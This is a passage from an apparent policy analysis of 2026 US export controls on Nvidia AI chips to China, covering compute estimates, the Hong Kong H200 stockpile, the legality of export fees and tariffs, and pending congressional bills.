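| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Not modelled | 1.5 million Huawei chips | Smuggled memory for Huawei's chips | Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia |

Epoch AI's newer figures suggest that the March comparison was too high. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same processor as H200s but less memory. A million H200s would be slightly more than that, rather than four times as much, but adding them would still more than double the year's supply.

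Much of Huawei's output in 2026 also depends on components it may struggle to replace. Epoch AI estimates that 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, though it calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. Another 750,000 use slower memory in place of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The foreign stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output would reach only about one million H100 equivalents a year by 2028.

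Smuggled Nvidia chips complicate the comparison further. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute. It is somewhat higher than the estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Chips have clearly gotten past the controls, but not enough to end China's shortage.

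Exports can also reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. The Institute for Progress calculated in March that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, because the two chips use the same scarce memory. At that rate, the United States loses 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gains. The calculation applies to new production, and the think tank found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would take chips from American customers.

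### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters' *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (November 6, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland.

An H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400, so the stock is worth:

600,000 × 15,800 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 4 million H20s

Nvidia's B300, the flagship of the Blackwell generation, performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 54,000. Measured by TPP, the stock is equivalent to about 176,000 B300s, or fewer chips from Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. That number changes if developers use 8-bit arithmetic, where the B300 has less of an advantage, or if memory bandwidth limits them.

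| Basis of comparison | 600,000 H200s in H20s | 600,000 H200s in B300s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 4 million | About 176,000 |
| 8-bit operations | About 4 million | About 264,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | About 720,000 | About 360,000 |

The stock of chips in Hong Kong amounts to 600,000 H100 equivalents, about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic production of AI compute, which would put the national total for that year at about 1.1 million and the stock at a little over half of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100 equivalents, so the Hong Kong chips could fill seven such sites.

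The stock is less than 3 percent of the roughly 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will produce in 2026. Releasing it would not come close to erasing the American lead, but it would relieve much of the shortage in China.

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth and other factors that affect this comparison. An H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of an H20, which supports the July 2025 letter's warning that judging the H20 by its processing power understated its usefulness.

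TPP also doesn't account for the links between chips. Large models are trained on thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from each other. Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell chips in a rack at full speed. Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192 chips, partly to compensate for weaker processors, but traffic between distant chips shares slower connections.

Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical performance developers get. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest more than 75 percent. The Hong Kong stock is therefore probably more useful, relative to Huawei's output, than the TPP comparison implies.

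### Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt

Reuters reported in May 2026 that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) cites Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, as saying that Nvidia had started deliveries by mid-July, but in very limited numbers.

Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. By November, Reuters reported, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

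On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 25. She said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them and had not included any in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

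Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause of the halt, but it also came days after Huang's resignation, and Caixin found the new management more cautious about China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Xinhua reported for Nvidia that quarter. Such a small share gives little support to Huang's argument that China funds American research, though unrestricted sales would have brought in far more. At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers reportedly paid, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 H200s, so the quarter's sales cannot account for most of the stock of chips in Hong Kong.

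Beijing's policy is the strongest evidence against the prediction that these sales will keep China dependent on Nvidia. It reserves H200s for training, where Huawei is weakest, and steers inference to domestic chips, which guarantees Huawei customers. Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) also described Chinese chipmakers as likely to gain share.

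Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that meets the export limits. If Beijing lets those cards in, developers could stay on CUDA without any H200s.

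AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a similar compromise, in which Washington would match the quality of exported chips to what China can make and keep the American compute lead at a fixed size. The H200 would be too powerful under such a rule, because the Institute for Progress found that it had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C.

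Supporters of sales could reply that Washington tried their policy too late, after years of controls had persuaded Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but it means Washington would find it hard to keep China dependent on American chips while using them as leverage. Companies build their work around suppliers they trust, and Washington had openly used the H20 to bargain.

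Those who warned that the sales would narrow the compute gap also misjudged Beijing. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s because China had no comparable chip and had not restricted them. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then offered a better chip, which fits his explanation, but Beijing has limited that one too. The millions of imported chips in the early scenarios have not arrived. The warnings' per-chip calculations still hold, and Beijing could add more than half a year of Huawei's output to China's supply by letting in the Hong Kong stock.

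The H200 has therefore been worth less to Beijing as a concession than demand from Chinese companies suggested. Washington is unlikely to get much in a future deal for allowing more sales of a chip that China is already keeping out. Beijing may hold out for Blackwell chips instead, which would add more compute per chip and be a bigger concession by the United States.

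## May a president trade or charge for permission to export, and who can stop it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives a president wide discretion to relax an export control, even as part of a deal with China, but much less discretion to collect money for doing so. Courts can rarely review decisions under the act, so most resistance to Trump's chip policy has come from Congress and his own officials.

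### What the 2018 act allows

ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code, permits export controls "only to the extent necessary" to keep other countries from obtaining goods that would add significantly to their military potential and so harm US security, to advance US foreign policy significantly, or to meet international obligations. Its more detailed purposes include preserving American military superiority and strengthening the defence industrial base. Officials must consider the effect on the US economy, and may use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement.

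Winning trade concessions is not on the list, but supporters of bargaining can argue that it fits, because a truce with Beijing is foreign policy and a steady supply of rare earths helps American missile makers. The words "only to the extent necessary" also limit imposing controls, not lifting them.

Opponents can reply that the act requires officials to further all of its objectives, and that a president who relaxes a control while the danger remains is sacrificing one to another. But read literally, that requirement would block many ordinary licences, because security and competitiveness often conflict.

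The objection is stronger when the government imposes a control in order to trade it away. If officials restrict design software mainly so they can lift the restriction a few weeks later, it is hard to see how security required it. The government would probably answer that holding China to an existing agreement is also foreign policy.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has openly linked export controls to the trade deal with China. In April 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked him about the affiliates rule, which Washington had suspended under the trade truce. Lutnick called the rule "a smart thing" to consider, but "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*.

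A court is unlikely to decide whether such an exchange is lawful, because ECRA exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that judges can still intervene when an agency violates a specific and mandatory prohibition. ECRA has no such prohibition on exchanging a control for soybeans, but it does have one on fees. Under its licensing section, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence.

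### Fifteen percent of H20 sales

In August 2025 Trump agreed to license H20 sales to China if Nvidia gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD accepted similar terms for its chips. Trump said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something". Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that might spread to other industries.

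The legal basis for the payments was unclear from the start. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". The government could call the payments voluntary, but Trump had described them as his condition for granting the licences.

Bessent argued that these chips raised no security concerns, but the government had restricted the H20 as a security risk only four months earlier. A payment to the US Treasury did not reduce any real risk, and if there was no risk, ECRA gave the government little reason to require a licence. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that considering revenue in licensing decisions could lead to ill-advised sales to potential adversaries.

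The arrangement may also violate the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids taxes and duties on goods "exported from any State". The clause binds Congress as well as the president. It allows user fees, which pay for a government service such as docking at a public port. But in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports because it looked too much like a tax, even though Congress had approved it as a user fee. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* suggested that the Nvidia deal might be struck down too. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see how anyone could call the 15 percent a user fee. It is a share of sales, which has little to do with what it costs BIS to process a licence.

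The government's best constitutional defence is that Nvidia can ship H20s from Taiwan to China without bringing them to the United States, so they are arguably not "exported from any State". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that this weakened the constitutional case against the charge, but pointed out that ECRA's ban on fees applies wherever the chips ship from.

### The 25 percent tariff on the H200

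For the H200, the administration collects its share as an import tariff. The chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, and the importer pays 25 percent of their value.

Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, a day before BIS relaxed its policy on H200 licences. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. His proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the covered goods as "not intended for use in the United States".

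The sums are small compared with federal revenue. If the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter were all H200s, and customs valued them at the sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million.

The import route looks safer because Congress has given the president power over import duties, while the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allowed the president to charge licence fees on imports. In February 2026 it ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the president could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law, but it contrasted that law with Section 232, which authorises duties. The route also separates the payment from the licence, since Customs collects the money and BIS issues the permission in a rule that does not mention a charge.

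But the geographical defence available for the H20 is weaker for the H200, because H200s pass through the United States and leave for China from an American state. Dong argues that the tariff is in substance a tax on exporting. She cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for export shipments because insurance was an integral part of exporting. The H200s probably would not enter the country without the testing requirement, so a court could see the tariff the same way.

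The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the arguments for the other side. The tariff could in principle apply to some chips for domestic use, and Nvidia could avoid it by making its chips for China in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision on agency powers may make them less deferential. The argument about domestic use is weak because the proclamation exempts so many domestic uses. The argument about moving production fits the stated aim of reducing dependence on foreign factories, but a tariff on chips that enter only for testing does little to supply American buyers.

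The ban on licence fees is probably the strongest objection to both charges. It covers any fee "in connection with" an application, which arguably includes one the government collects under a different law. Trump presented the 25 percent charge as part of the deal when he announced the H200 sales, so the tariff and the licences are hard to treat as unrelated.

### Who could sue?

The companies that pay have little reason to go to court. If Nvidia won, the government could stop granting the licences.

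Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers and buyers whose orders are delayed. She adds that the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, could probably sue on its members' behalf. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the charge caused and that a court could remedy. Dong's argument that competitors have standing depends on Trump's suggestion that he granted the licences because of the payments. But a court might strike down the charge and leave the licences in place, which would not help competitors. Nvidia's halt in H200 shipments also makes it harder to show that any injury is imminent.

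A state that taxes Nvidia's profits could avoid some of these difficulties, because its injury would come from the charge itself. California, for example, could argue that the payments reduce the income it can tax. It would need to show that Nvidia absorbed at least part of the cost instead of passing it all on to Chinese buyers.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting ECRA's ban on fees. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in Delaware that January, arguing that the government could not require the payments. They asked only for access to company records, so winning would not cancel the arrangement.

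### Congress and the defence bill

In August 2025, members of both parties objected to the payments. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned against giving the government an incentive to license technology that would improve Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that putting a price on security concerns signaled to China and American allies that US principles were negotiable.

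Since then the parties have largely agreed about the chips and differed over whom to blame. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has attacked Nvidia's lobbying, while Democrats have focused more on the administration. ChinaTechNews' *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked Lutnick and other officials to preserve all records on Nvidia's exports to China, saying they doubted the government could enforce its controls. It also cites procurement notices, seen by the news agency AFP, in which a Chinese university with defence links bought H200s through a third party that autumn. Some Republicans may go further than Banks. Senator Tom Cotton plans to pursue an investigation of Nvidia even if it implicates Trump, according to a headline on the news site Political Wire.

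Congress nearly limited the president's discretion in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of these chips, supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. BIS's January 2026 rule includes a similar protection for American buyers, but BIS can change its own rule without public notice.

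By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add three other measures to the next defence bill. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in early December this one still needed final votes and the president's signature.

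| Bill | What it would change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers would get first call on advanced chips | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips; limits on remote access | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
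| Chip Security Act | Commerce would have to require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing foreign chipmaking machines in China | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would gain explicit power to control remote access to chips | Not passed as a separate bill by mid-November |

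The AI OVERWATCH Act would do the most to limit chip bargaining. It would bar Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing for at least 18 months, though he could still allow H200 sales and suspend the affiliates rule again. The 30-day congressional review is a weaker limit than this ban because Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a licence. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can block an executive decision only through a measure that the president can veto.

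The Chip Security Act leaves more to the administration. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives Commerce a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips but lets the department choose among several, including periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or operators could move diverted chips before the auditors arrive.

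The Remote Access Security Act would add to the executive's powers. Its supporters want to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad that they could not import. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where the machines ultimately served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. BIS's November rule has since restricted large arrangements of this kind, but a later administration could withdraw it in another trade deal. A ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would be harder to trade away.

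Nvidia's position has shifted. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, and asked Huang why he now supported it. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. That software would make a tracking requirement easier for Nvidia to meet.

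The MATCH Act matters more to equipment makers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so ASML could continue servicing them with US permission. The administration could still use these licences in talks with Beijing or with allies.

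### Bessent, Lutnick and Megaspeed

None of these bills would require the Commerce Department to put a particular company on the Entity List. In November 2026, the administration had an unusually public internal dispute over the department's failure to list one.

Megaspeed, a Singapore technology company and Nvidia customer, has been accused of illegally diverting American chips to China. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House Situation Room meeting on November 5 why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing efforts to act against the company because he feared escalating the trade war with China. The Commerce Department said "no such conversation" had taken place.

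In a CNBC interview on November 13, Bessent did not deny the tension. He said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). His account supports the claim that Commerce was the obstacle, but not the sources' explanation of Lutnick's motives. Curi and Caputo also found that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. A decision not to list a company requires no published rule, so it can serve as a concession to China without appearing in any agreement.

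The dispute became harder for the administration to contain because of Huang. Nvidia announced on November 12 that he would step down, after he had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation and accuses Washington of inventing spy stories as "a pretext for imposing a technological blockade".

Days later BIS released the remote-access rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Bessent, who had openly used the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip, was now pressing for tighter controls, while the Commerce Department, which enforces them, faced accusations of protecting the truce.

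Senators have voted to subpoena Lutnick if he does not attend a hearing on December 17 about Nvidia chips in China. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, shortly before the truce is due to expire on January 10. They can then demand documents and testimony about past licences on their own, but to enact new export restrictions they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
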